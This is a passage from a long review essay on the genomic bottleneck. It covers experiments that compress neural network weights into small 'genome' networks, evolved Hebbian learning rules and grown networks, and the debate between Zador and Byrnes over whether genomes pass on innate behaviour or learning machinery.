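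The compression ratios also depend heavily on the size of the p-network. The g-networks for HalfCheetah and BeamRider are similar in size, but the ratio is 4.9-fold for HalfCheetah and 3,500-fold for BeamRider because the HalfCheetah p-network had far fewer parameters to compress. BeamRider is a fairly undemanding test, since training only doubled the score of a network with random weights.

### A head start without faster learning

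Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that, on CIFAR-10, compression improved the regenerated networks' innate performance but did not change how fast they learned. When they shifted each learning curve to begin where a network with random initial weights reached the same accuracy, the curves matched. A regenerated network that started at 76% accuracy took as long to improve further as an ordinary network that had trained to 76%.

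In this experiment, a small genome passed on a compressed solution to a particular task but no improvement in the ability to learn it. So a tight limit on information doesn't by itself restrict a genome to passing on learning machinery.

The objective included only the error before training and did not reward faster learning, so the experiment doesn't show that genomes are bad at passing on the ability to learn quickly. Gradient descent was the learning rule throughout, and the g-network could not improve it. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising learning rules together with wiring as a future extension.

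They justify the focus on innate performance with a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is alive at time t, c(t) is the fraction of its responses that are correct, and α is how strongly mistakes reduce survival. For example, if α = 0.1 and animals don't learn, one that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of being alive after ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. When Shuvaev and colleagues ran the model with learning included, animals with high innate performance took over the population within several dozen generations. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

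In a control experiment on the digits, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which kept their values but destroyed their arrangement. The network then started at chance but learned markedly faster than a network with ordinary random weights, so the values alone improved learning speed without any innate performance. A genome could specify a suitable range of starting weights with only a few numbers per layer.

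In a news item about the work, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests that the genome's limits may help us learn quickly. The CIFAR-10 learning curves don't support this, so any support has to come from tests in which the networks were transferred to a new task.

### Moving to a new task

The first transfer test failed. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network trained on digits and then trained the regenerated network on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suggest that both tasks are too simple to require general knowledge about images. The compressed digit network's filters resembled edge detectors, while the ordinary network's resembled individual digits. The compressed network's features therefore seemed more general, but evidently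 not general enough to help with clothing.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers (SVHN) went much better. Copying all the trained weights without compression cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Generating the weights from g-networks worked equally well, with 92 times fewer parameters to transfer. (That is the figure in the text, although the labels on the published plot refer to the 146-fold version.)

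Compression did better than copying when only the early layers were transferred. With the first layer generated by a g-network and the other eight random, the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when the first layer was an exact copy. A network with eight random layers can hardly start much above chance, so the gain seems to come from faster learning rather than higher starting accuracy. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Apparently the early layers held features common to many pictures, while the last layers held features specific to CIFAR-10.

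In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced odd gaits, such as tumbling on the head or sliding along on the back, that earned as much reward as running. Networks regenerated from the g-network used only conventional gaits. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed network took much longer because it had to unlearn its odd gait.

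These results give some support to Zador's idea that the bottleneck works as a regularizer, especially since the benefit appears on changed tasks. On the original image tasks, each tighter bottleneck lowered innate performance, with no sign of an optimum at an intermediate size. The transfer tests also don't include an ordinary regularizer for comparison, such as a penalty on large weights, so any method of discouraging overfitting might have improved the cheetah's gait.

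### How closely the model resembles evolution

The method differs most from biology in the second step of the cycle, where the genome changes to match what the p-network has just learned. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Animals have no comparable way to write their learned synapses into their DNA.

Shuvaev and colleagues concede that this is biologically unrealistic, but reply that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. They also describe their algorithm as an implementation of the Baldwin effect. When animals benefit from learning a behaviour quickly, those whose genomes happen to bring them closer to it at birth need less learning and leave more descendants. Over many generations, the genome comes to encode more of the behaviour, so less has to be learned. The result looks Lamarckian, although no animal has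 passed on anything it learned.

The Baldwin effect makes the end result plausible, but it provides much less guidance than the algorithm does. Natural selection acts only on the survival and reproduction of whole animals, whereas the g-network for the first layer received the correct values of 100,000 individual weights in each cycle of the digit experiment. The experiment therefore shows that compressible, high-performing networks exist, which is how Shuvaev and colleagues state their finding on digits, but it doesn't show that selection could find them.

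The larger digit genome contains about 63,000 bits by the earlier count. Even at 1 bit per generation, Worden's limit for four offspring per pair, selection could accumulate that much information in 63,000 generations. It is unclear, however, whether small random changes to the g-network would lead step by step to a good solution.

Gradient descent raises the same doubt, since it calculates which way to change every parameter. Shuvaev and colleagues used it in both loops for efficiency. They say that evolution has no gradient to follow and succeeds because it works on enormous numbers of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Granier and colleagues report that Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) applied evolutionary strategies, which try random variations and favour the better ones, to the probabilities of connection between cell types. This produced networks with innate abilities, including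 motor control, which partly addresses the doubt by showing that a search without gradients can produce at least some innate abilities.

#### What the genome gets for free

The g-networks also receive information that isn't counted in their size. In the digit network, five bits of each input unit's label give its horizontal position and five give its vertical position. The labels use a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by only one bit. For example, 3 and 4 are 010 and 110 in Gray code, while in ordinary binary they are 011 and 100, which differ in all three bits. Neighbouring pixels therefore have similar labels, which makes it easier for a g-network to find rules based on position.

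The digit network has 1,594 units, so its labels take up 15,940 bits. Adding them to the genome would reduce the compression from 322-fold to about 257-fold, or from 1,038-fold to about 572-fold with the smaller g-network. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that a genome wouldn't need to store the labels. This is reasonable, since dividing cells can generate addresses and chemical gradients can indicate position, but those processes also need instructions, which the model doesn't include.

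The 2021 preprint explains that its model deliberately leaves out the geometric space that HyperNEAT builds in. A neuron's binary label can carry information other than position, such as whether the neuron is excitatory or inhibitory, which makes the scheme more general than one based on coordinates. For the input pixels, however, the labels do contain coordinates.

The reported compression also leaves out the architecture. The CIFAR-10 p-network was convolutional from the start, so the g-networks only had to generate its filters. Convolution alone can save a very large number of weights, as the earlier example showed, but the reported compression counts neither that saving nor the instructions a genome would need to specify convolution.

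#### Parameters are not bits

Shuvaev and colleagues use a genome's number of parameters as a stand-in for its information content. The compression ratio is the same in bits only if parameters in both networks need equal precision. If 4 bits per weight were enough for the p-network but the g-network needed 32 bits per parameter, the 322-fold compression would be only about 40-fold in bits. A g-network may well need more precision, because each of its parameters affects thousands of weights.

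Large artificial networks also contain a lot of redundancy. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy. Any high compression ratio is therefore partly due to the p-network being larger than its task required.

### From thousands to hundreds of thousands

The highest successful compression, about 3,500-fold, is less than a hundredth of the 400,000-fold figure for the human cortex. Koulakov told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that technology cannot yet match that figure.

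Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could in principle achieve much greater compression, because the smallest possible genome grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons. Like the molecular tags described earlier, unique labels for N neurons need only log₂ N binary digits each, and the g-network needs one input for each digit in both labels. If the g-network's first layer has 30 units, it has 600 incoming weights for a thousand neurons and 2,220 for 10^11, so this part of the genome less than quadruples when the number of neurons increases by a factor of 100 million.

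They contrast this with other ways of compressing a network. Pruning removes most of the connections but still requires a list of those that remain, and that list would take about 260 terabytes for the cortex. The hypernetworks of Ha, Dai and Le store a set of numbers for every neuron, so their size grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons.

The logarithm gives the minimum size of a g-network that can distinguish all the neurons. A g-network of that size can generate a weight for every pair of neurons, but the weights may be useless. The size needed to generate good weights depends on how complicated the wiring must be. The published results hint at this. The CIFAR-10 network has about twice as many parameters as the digit network, yet its g-networks were more than seven times as large and still lost more accuracy, 13 percentage points compared with 4. Testing the claim would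 require enlarging the p-network while keeping the task fixed, and measuring how much the g-network had to grow to maintain innate performance.

### Adding chance to the wiring

In the 2024 algorithm, a given genome always produces the same network. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024) added chance in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. Their version, the stochastic genomic bottleneck, sorts neurons into cell types, and its genome stores a mean and a spread for the weights between each pair of types. Development then draws each weight at random from the distribution for its pair. With 16 types on each side of a layer of 128 by 128 connections, the genome stores 512 numbers in place of 16,384 weights.

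On both MNIST and CIFAR images, the deterministic version had better innate performance at low compression, but the stochastic version did better at high compression. Lachi and colleagues attribute the stochastic version's weaker performance at low compression to a penalty in their training method that keeps the spread above zero, so some noise always remains. They suggest that chance may be especially useful in large brains, which need the most compression. Besides adding chance, their version replaces the earlier version's g-network with a table of cell types, so we can't tell from the comparison which change produced the advantage at high compression.

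The noise reduced performance in some movement tasks. Even without compression, when there were as many cell types as neurons in a layer, the stochastic networks earned about 75% of an ordinary network's reward with a simulated four-legged ant and about 45% with HalfCheetah. Performance fell gradually as the number of types decreased, then dropped sharply at around 16.

To isolate the effect of chance, Lachi and colleagues compared sampled ant networks with a "mean network", in which every weight takes its average value. The sampled networks did better on average. Their explanation uses the curvature of the loss, the error that training reduces:

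average loss of sampled networks − loss of mean network ≈ ½ Σ λᵢ E[ρᵢ²]

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and E[ρᵢ²] is the average squared random deviation in that direction. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the sum is positive and noise raises the average loss. If it curves downwards in some directions, noise can lower the average loss. Gradient descent makes this more likely, because it reduces the spread of the deviations where the loss curves upwards and increases it where the loss curves downwards.

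A simpler effect may also contribute. In the mean network, all neurons of one type have the same incoming weights, so they all compute the same thing. Random differences allow them to do different jobs. If so, the experiment shows that neurons of the same type shouldn't be identical, but the differences could come from experience rather than chance.

Lachi and colleagues also drew 100 networks from one genome and tested each on different bodies and terrains. Networks that controlled a normal ant well tended to control a long-legged one well too (a correlation of 0.64). For a four-legged robot, performance on stairs and on rough ground was nearly uncorrelated (0.065). They interpret this as specialisation, with different individuals suited to different niches. With a correlation near zero, some networks will be good on stairs and bad on rough ground, but specialists that gave up one skill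 to gain the other would produce a negative correlation.

Like the earlier experiments, these used gradients. Lachi and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept, not an accurate account of evolution. They suggest selecting the best sampled networks and training them on new tasks with less data. This would test learning speed directly, but they did not run the experiment.

### A modular network

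In June 2026, Hamidi and colleagues published a study that used a g-network to connect repeated modules. They started from reservoir computing, which uses a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other. The recurrent network's connections stay fixed, and training changes only a simple output layer that takes the network's activity as input.

Their networks receive a string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time. In the parity task, the network must output whether the sum of the last n digits is odd or even. In the matching task, it must output whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier. Both tasks require more memory as n increases.

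Hamidi and colleagues first train a module of 20 to 80 neurons on the task for n = 2. Once its accuracy exceeds 98%, they copy it, freeze the copy's input and internal connections, and assign the copy to n = 3. They continue in this way, with each module feeding the next. Earlier work had shown that copying the connections between modules doesn't work, so they compared training these connections directly with generating them using a g-network.

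Direct training requires many more parameters than the g-network. With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 6,400 weights, so the 38 links needed to reach n = 40 have 243,200 weights. The g-network needs roughly 3,000 parameters for the same task, a compression of about 80-fold, and its size barely changes as more modules are added.

This g-network also has to learn its own labels. It describes each neuron with ten adjustable numbers, which count towards the g-network's size, so the objection about free labels is much weaker here. But this makes the g-network grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a module, rather than to the logarithm of that number.

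The generated connections were much more alike from module to module, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. Hamidi and colleagues also broke the weights down into basic patterns. Reconstructing 90% of the structure across 30 modules took two to six patterns for the generated weights and more than 20 for the directly trained weights. Some of this regularity was inevitable, because a small network that takes the module number as an input tends to produce similar weights for different modules. But the experiment also showed that connections this regular were good enough to solve the tasks.

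In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, networks with generated connections were also more robust to random changes in their weights. But every network received changes of the same absolute size, and the two methods produced weights on different scales. If the generated weights were larger, the same change would have affected them less, which could explain part of the advantage.

Hamidi and colleagues report higher "learning efficiency" for the g-network, but they define this as the hardest task solved divided by the number of trained parameters. It doesn't measure how quickly a network learns from experience, and some g-networks took longer to get started than directly trained networks, depending on their random starting weights. The study doesn't measure innate performance either, because the researchers trained the output connections throughout. It adds evidence that a small genome can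 generate useful wiring, but doesn't test whether the CIFAR-10 split between innate performance and learning speed holds more generally.

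## Experiments in which the genome carries learning rules

In the weight-compression experiments, the genome encoded the starting weights and could not change the learning rule. In other researchers' experiments, each network starts with random weights, and evolution mainly changes the rules that update those weights.

### An adjustable Hebbian rule

Most of these experiments use the same formula for how much a connection changes at each step:

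Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

Here x is the activity of the sending (pre-synaptic) neuron and y is the activity of the receiving (post-synaptic) neuron. A scales the product of the two activities, B and C scale each activity separately, and D is a constant. The learning rate η scales the total. With η = 0.1, A = 1, B = C = 0 and D = −0.2, for example, the weight rises by 0.08 when both neurons have an activity of 1 and falls by 0.02 when either is silent. This is ordinary Hebbian learning with slow forgetting. Other coefficients give different rules, including some that weaken a connection when its neurons are active together.

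The outer loop chooses the coefficients by trying random variations and favouring those whose networks do well. The coefficients then stay fixed for a lifetime, while the inner loop uses them to change the weights.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave every connection its own rule. Their networks started each episode with random weights and learned to drive a simulated racing car and to make a four-legged robot walk. On the car task, a rule with only the A term failed, but all the versions with more terms succeeded. The networks with evolved rules could also handle a kind of leg damage that was absent from training, while a network with fixed weights could not.

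However, such a genome is five times as large as a list of the network's weights, because it stores a rule of five numbers for each connection instead of a single weight.

Giving each connection its own rule also need not produce any learning. If A, B and C are all zero, the weight changes by ηD at every step, whatever the neurons do. With ηD = 0.02, a weight that starts at 0.05 reaches 2.05 after 100 steps, and nearly all of that value comes from the genome. A set of such rules effectively encodes a list of weights. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, similarly suspected that the rules in earlier results encoded specific dynamics for each synapse instead of a general ability to learn. They proposed that having fewer rules would force evolution to find general ones.

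### Sharing rules between connections

Palm and colleagues tested this by evolving both a small set of rules and the choice of which rule each connection used. They planned to train each robot on four versions of its body and test it on a fifth, with front legs 50% longer. The shared rules failed even on the bodies used for training. With one rule for every 128 connections, the robot travelled an average distance of 0 on its normal body, compared with 928 when each connection had its own rule and 1,545 for a network with fixed weights.

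Palm and colleagues attribute the poor result more to the search method than to the hypothesis. It is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections will use it, and hard to assign connections to rules that don't work yet. A different optimiser raised the distance to 555, still well below the alternatives.

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem by starting with a rule for each connection. They evolved the rules, grouped similar ones, replaced each group with a single rule, and resumed evolution. Repeating this reduced the number of rules from 12,288 to 384, and the numbers needed to specify them from 61,440 to 1,920. They then tested the networks on 30 robot bodies not used in training.

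On average, the networks with merged rules did better on these bodies than networks with one rule per connection, but the gain was within one standard deviation, so the evidence that merging helped generalisation is weak. Merging did make the genome much smaller without hurting generalisation. Networks with fixed weights did about as well if they had trained on noisy inputs, which is an ordinary way of making a network robust.

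The reduction is also smaller than it looks, because the count leaves out the table that assigns connections to rules. Identifying one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so a table for 12,288 connections takes about 105,000 bits. The rules themselves take about 61,000 bits, at 32 bits per number. Including the table reduces the saving from 32-fold to about 12-fold, and most of this genome would specify which rule each connection uses.

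### Building rules from neurons

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, removed the need for a table. In their scheme, each coefficient of a connection's rule is the product of two numbers, one belonging to the sending neuron and one to the receiving neuron. A layer with n inputs and m outputs then needs 4(n + m) numbers instead of 4nm. (A rule here has four numbers instead of five, because a signal from elsewhere in the network replaces η.)

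Their main network has 15 inputs and 64 hidden neurons that also connect to one another, so it has 5,056 changeable weights (15 × 64 + 64 × 64).

| What the genome stores | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 5,056 |
| A rule for each connection | 20,224 |
| Terms for each neuron | 828 |
| One rule for the whole network | 4 |

The genome also contains 519 other numbers, including the fixed weights of the output layer, so the two versions that Wang and colleagues compared have 20,743 and 1,347 numbers in total.

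The task was to find the goal in a random maze. The network's inputs were the 3 by 3 squares around its position, its last action and its last reward. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and every other step lost 0.01. A lifetime consisted of eight attempts at the same maze, each lasting up to 200 steps. The first two attempts didn't count towards fitness, and the eighth counted three times as much as the third. This weighting rewarded improvement with experience, which the weight-compression experiments did not. Evolution took at least 15,000 generations of 360 genomes, each tested on 12 mazes, or about 65 million lifetimes.

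A fixed network can't do well here, because the maze is new in every lifetime. In mazes of 15 by 15 squares, a network with fixed weights and no memory scored −1.60, not much better than random movement at −1.93. Taking the shortest routes would have scored 0.82.

Wang and colleagues tested the evolved genomes on 2,048 new mazes of each size. Among networks with 64 hidden neurons, per-neuron terms gave the best results of all the learning rules. They beat the full set of per-connection rules, although those can represent everything the per-neuron terms can and more. They also beat a set of merged rules of the same total size in the small and medium mazes. (Wang and colleagues merged the rules only once, whereas the original method does so repeatedly.)

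It isn't clear that the smaller genome did better because its rules were more general. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger genomes may overfit the training mazes, but also that they are harder to evolve. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so they were new examples of the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues also ran evolution only twice for each method.

Two versions with even smaller genomes performed much worse. One had half as many hidden neurons and needed only 707 numbers, and the other was a network of eight neurons with a full rule for each connection. Both also had fewer changeable weights, so the smaller genome may not have been the only cause.

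Wang and colleagues also evolved LSTMs, whose weights stay fixed for life and which remember only through their changing activity. The LSTMs typically did well from the start but stopped improving after about the third attempt. The networks with learning rules started badly but kept improving, and ended up ahead in the larger mazes. The network with per-neuron terms had a genome of 1,347 numbers and 5,120 numbers that could change during life. The LSTM of the same width had a genome of 20,805 numbers and only 128 numbers that could change during life.

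What these rules could learn depended partly on whether the network received a reward signal. Palm and colleagues note that their robots received no information about reward during life, so the robots could not have adjusted to a new goal. Wang and colleagues supplied the reward as an input and added a modulator, a neuron whose output scales all the weight changes in a layer, roughly as dopamine does in the brain. This added only 130 numbers to the genome and clearly improved performance.

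#### From neurons to cell types

A human genome would still be too small to store separate terms for every neuron. With eight numbers per neuron, 10^11 neurons need 8 × 10^11 numbers. Even at one bit each, that is over 130 times what the genome can hold.

Cell types offer a way around this problem. In the modelling framework of Granier and colleagues, each kind of connection has its own wiring pattern and learning function. Their imaginary cortex, described earlier, has four kinds of connection, so one five-number rule for each would take 640 bits at 32 bits per number. The roughly 1,000 bits that describe the wiring already specify which kind goes where. Adding more neurons of the same types increases neither figure. The experiments with merged and per-neuron rules did not test this arrangement.

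### Later work on evolved rules

At least two later projects have applied evolved Hebbian rules to more complex robots. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) used them to control simulated robots modelled on a dung beetle and a gecko, and a physical version of the beetle. The robot starts walking when its feet touch the ground. As it walks, its network's weights keep changing in a repeating cycle.

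Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, studied what such cycles do. They returned to one rule per connection, with no limit on the size of the genome, and also rescaled the weights to stop them from growing indefinitely. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner used in the weight-compression experiments, the network has 368 weights and 1,840 evolved numbers. It scored about 6,400 when its rules acted at every step, compared with about 3,500 for a fixed network with the same number of evolved numbers.

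The better score came from weight changes that helped produce the gait, not from learning to run. The weights oscillated at the same frequencies as the legs, about 4 and 8 times a second, and when the researchers froze the weights, the robot could no longer move properly. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that evolution had tuned this shared rhythm instead of creating a way to learn.

They then made the rules act less often and respond to average activity over several steps. The weights now soon settled, the score rose to about 7,400, and freezing the weights had little effect. When the robot ran into a 50-kilogram pendulum, its weights changed briefly and then returned to almost their previous values. That looks more like recovering an inherited pattern than acquiring new knowledge, so even a genome made entirely of learning rules can carry innate behaviour.

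Tests on a robot with damaged legs gave some evidence of useful adaptation. Networks with evolved learning rules scored higher than a conventionally trained network when the damage affected a leg that had been intact throughout training, but they scored lower than that network on the kinds of damage used in training.

### Networks that grow from rules

Other models use rules to build the initial network. Barabási and Beynon made the gene-compatibility model described earlier trainable by letting its tables hold any number instead of only 0 or 1. They then used gradient descent to adjust the tables so that the resulting network could recognise handwritten digits without further training. The tables give the network this innate ability but no learning rule.

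The model saved little space when it stored a separate list of active genes for each input neuron. To encode a simple classifier with 7,840 weights and match the 93% accuracy of ordinary training, it needed nine genes and 90% as many parameters as the classifier had weights. With one gene, or about 10% as many parameters, accuracy was only about 25%. When a neuron's position determined its active genes, about 10% as many parameters were enough to reach nearly 93%.

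In a larger network of about 620,000 weights, the gene model reached over 90% accuracy with fewer than 0.1% as many parameters as weights, and over 80% with about 150 parameters. The smaller version is a 4,000-fold compression, about four times what Shuvaev and colleagues achieved at similar accuracy. However, the parameter count excludes the neurons' positions, and much of the compression has little to do with biology. Barabási and Beynon also tried a random basis, which mixes a few fixed random patterns of weights and trains only the proportions. It needed about as many parameters as the gene model for the same accuracy, except at the smallest sizes, where the gene model did better. Evidently, a network can recognise these digits with few adjustable numbers even when the form of compression is arbitrary.

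#### Growth and learning together

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, combined growth with learning. The 54 numbers in their genome control how chemical signals spread and how cells respond to them. A single cell divides, some of its descendants become neurons, and these grow connections by following the signals. The finished network then learns by a rule with two numbers, a learning rate and a decay rate, which are the same for all connections.

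They grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them on CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. For each network, they looked for the best of 75 settings of the learning rule. The last column of the table gives the share of the gain that disappears if all networks must use the same setting.

| Score without learning | Networks | Average gain with the best setting | Gain lost with a shared setting |
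|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 47,638 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 200 to 350 | 1,235 | 35.7 | 52% |
| 350 to 450 | 256 | 60.6 | 86% |
| 450 to 475 | 102 | 22.5 | 89% |
| 475 or more | 769 | 7.7 | 100% |

Learning helped networks that already worked fairly well and did almost nothing for the 95% that worked badly. Medvid and colleagues conclude that the inherited pattern of connections mattered more than the learning rule. To check whether growth itself produced better patterns, they built random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent grown ones. Of these, 0.56% were competent, compared with 4.7% of networks grown from random genomes. The two groups also had different distributions of weights, which may account for part of the gap.

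The rule could still produce real adaptation. In one test, the researchers doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier partway through an attempt. Networks that began learning only after the change benefited about two-thirds as much as those that had been learning all along.

Evolution did not use this ability. Medvid and colleagues evolved genomes with and without the two learning numbers, in 30 runs each. On CartPole, both versions reached a perfect score within two generations. On Acrobot, a harder task in which a two-part arm must be swung up, both reached the same plateau. When one part of the arm doubled in mass partway through, the genomes with evolvable learning scored slightly lower (0.775 versus 0.786, not significant after correction) and improved more slowly. Evolution had found networks that could handle either mass without learning.

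The result probably depends on the tasks. A fixed controller can balance a pole even if the physics changes slightly, so learning can add little. But an animal has to learn the route through a maze built after it was born, because its innate reactions can't encode that route. The study also used an extremely simple learning rule, so it doesn't show that topology would matter more than a richer rule.

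A simulation of cortical growth seems to show the opposite pattern, with no innate performance and very fast learning. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, grew a network of 85 neurons using rules inferred from gene activity in mice. The network recognised digits only at chance level at first, but reached 92% accuracy after one pass through the training data. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one independent researcher and no one else appears to have checked it. The paper also reports 200,400 synapses, but the network's 85 by 85 table has only 7,225 entries. Training changed more than 67,000 ordinary weights on either side of the grown part, while the simple classifier above reaches 93% with 7,840 weights and no grown part. Zhou says a random network failed to learn quickly, but doesn't report its accuracy after training.

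### What these models say about animal genomes

In the maze experiments, a genome with 828 numbers for its learning rules, plus a fixed output layer and a few other parts, can produce a network that learns its way around an unfamiliar maze. Useful learning rules can therefore fit through the genomic bottleneck, at least for some small tasks in networks with a few thousand connections.

These experiments don't show that animal genomes contain learning rules in place of innate behaviour. Wang and colleagues reset the changeable weights to random values at the start of each life, so their genomes could store little except ways to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the learning rule, so their genomes could store only starting weights. Both groups had largely decided what the genome would carry before evolution or training began.

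A better test would limit the genome to a fixed number of bits and let evolution divide them between initial wiring and learning rules, in a world where some things stay the same for thousands of generations and others change every lifetime. Medvid and colleagues came closest, since their genomes could specify both, but neither of their tasks required information that an animal could only learn during its lifetime.

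## Does the argument favour innate behaviour or learning machinery?

People have drawn two conclusions from the genome's small size. Zador concludes that evolution passes on behaviour in compressed form. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that evolution passes on learning algorithms, a reward function and many reflexes, and that most of the human brain is useless until it has learned something. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, largely agrees with Byrnes but considers the reward function the most important part. He explained why to Patel in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

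### Three readings of the same gap

Zador's case depends on time as well as genome size. Many animals function well after about twelve days of life (10^6 seconds), and some after little more than a day (10^5 seconds). Zador doubts that even a very clever learning algorithm could learn enough from so little experience. He concludes that much of these animals' behaviour is innate, including most of what insects do and some complex vertebrate behaviour, such as courtship rituals.

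He also explains why selection would favour innate behaviour. Suppose two species reach the same adult performance, but species X has 98% of it at birth while species Y has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of X's young survive that month, and they breed sooner, so X outcompetes Y. Y can still win if learning eventually makes it perform better than innate behaviour could, which is more likely where conditions change within a lifetime.

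Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part is useful before it has learned anything. A part "learns from scratch" if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance, like those of an artificial network with random weights. Byrnes puts the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum in this group. He calls these and a few smaller areas the Learning Subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the human brain's volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth, form most of the Steering Subsystem.

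This is not a blank-slate theory, because the Learning Subsystem inherits its learning rules, its rules for turning what it has learned into output, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. Byrnes says that a cortex with a different learning algorithm in each of 50,000 patches would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts the real cortex is like that.

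*Two subsystems* (2026) compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that meets specific real-world requirements, such as which form to attach to a Californian tax return. Genetic examples would be getting goosebumps when cold, or contracting certain muscles to vomit. When food runs short, the same kind of code would produce hunger, reduce fertility and start rewarding the cortex for finding food. These rewards steer learning. In a deliberately simplified example, human and squirrel cortexes run similar algorithms, but the human's learns to seek status and the squirrel's learns to bury nuts because their brainstems reward different things.

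Byrnes interprets Yudkowsky's estimate of 7.5 megabytes for the brain's share of the genome in the same way. He expects those megabytes to resemble a machine-learning team's code repository. One part would contain learning algorithms, network architectures and settings, and another would contain reward functions, reflexes and miscellaneous tasks like regulating the heartbeat.

According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Pretraining gives a language model a single, mathematically simple goal, but Marblestone suspects that the brain has many goals, which switch on in different areas at different stages of development and so act as a curriculum. Patel replied that this would explain how such a small genome can build an intelligent brain, since a reward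 function can be a single line of Python and a thousand of them take up little space.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an online essay, guesses that it would take thousands of lines to describe our innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes or wants. At 40 characters per line, a thousand lines take 40 kilobytes, or about half a percent of 7.5 megabytes. A million lines take 40 megabytes, and a billion take 40 gigabytes. On these guesses, the reward circuitry fits easily into the genome, but a full list of adult desires might not.

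Zador and Byrnes disagree less than it seems, because Zador counts behaviours across all animals, while Byrnes counts brain tissue, mostly in humans. Even if 90% of a brain's volume started out useless, the other 10% could still produce plenty of innate behaviour, and Byrnes says his hypothesis allows for this. He criticises Zador's paper for treating the brain as a single thing and never considering that the cortex might learn in a completely different way from the brainstem. Their actual disagreement is over whether the cortex inherits any content of its own.

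### What an animal could inherit, and how to tell

An animal could inherit at least five kinds of thing that affect its behaviour, and each calls for a different test.

| Inherited | What it is | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour | An action, or a link from a cue to an action | Prevent the animal from watching or practising it, and see whether the first attempt is already complete |
| A representation | Neurons that respond to one kind of thing, such as a face or a location | Record from the neurons at the first encounter |
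| A wiring bias | Connections that make a certain representation easier to learn, or fix where it forms | Check that the response is absent at first, then see whether it forms in the same place in each animal and moves if the inputs do |
| A learning rule | A way for experience to change synapses | Block changes at synapses, and see whether old abilities survive while new ones fail to form |
| A reward function | Signals that mark outcomes as good or bad | See whether an inexperienced animal will learn an arbitrary new action to get the outcome |

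An inherited reward function can easily look like an inherited behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem rewards good singing but has no instructions for how to sing. The bird tries out sounds, keeps those that are rewarded, and ends up with the song of its species. Every bird of the species would learn the song without a teacher, so people would call it innate. Unlike birds that inherited the song itself, these birds would sing poorly at first, and they would never improve if they couldn't hear themselves.

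Experiments meant to withhold experience can also fail to remove all of it. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, considered a chick's pecking innate. His critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Isolating a chick after it hatches would not remove that experience. Lehrman also objected more broadly that calling a behaviour innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops.

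#### Spiders and deer mice

Spiders are the standard example of an inherited behaviour. Zador says they are ready to hunt from birth, and Shuvaev and colleagues use web-building to make the same point. Both treat this as obvious and don't describe an experiment. A proper test would raise spiders alone from the egg, stop them from practising with silk, and examine the first web each one builds. If that web is complete, the spider has inherited the building routine and not just a liking for good webs. But the routine can't be a fixed list of movements, because each web has to fit a different gap between twigs.

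The evidence is better for burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels that differ greatly in length and complexity. In the experiments that Zador cites, foster mothers of one species raised pups of the other. The pups later dug burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster mothers.

Cross-fostering does not rule out learning by trial and error. A mouse might inherit a preference for the feel of a long tunnel and keep digging until it has one, much like Byrnes's imaginary bird. Filming each mouse as it digs its first burrow would help test for this. Fostering also begins after birth, so it can't exclude effects of the womb. Transferring embryos between species would help with that problem.

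#### Looming shapes

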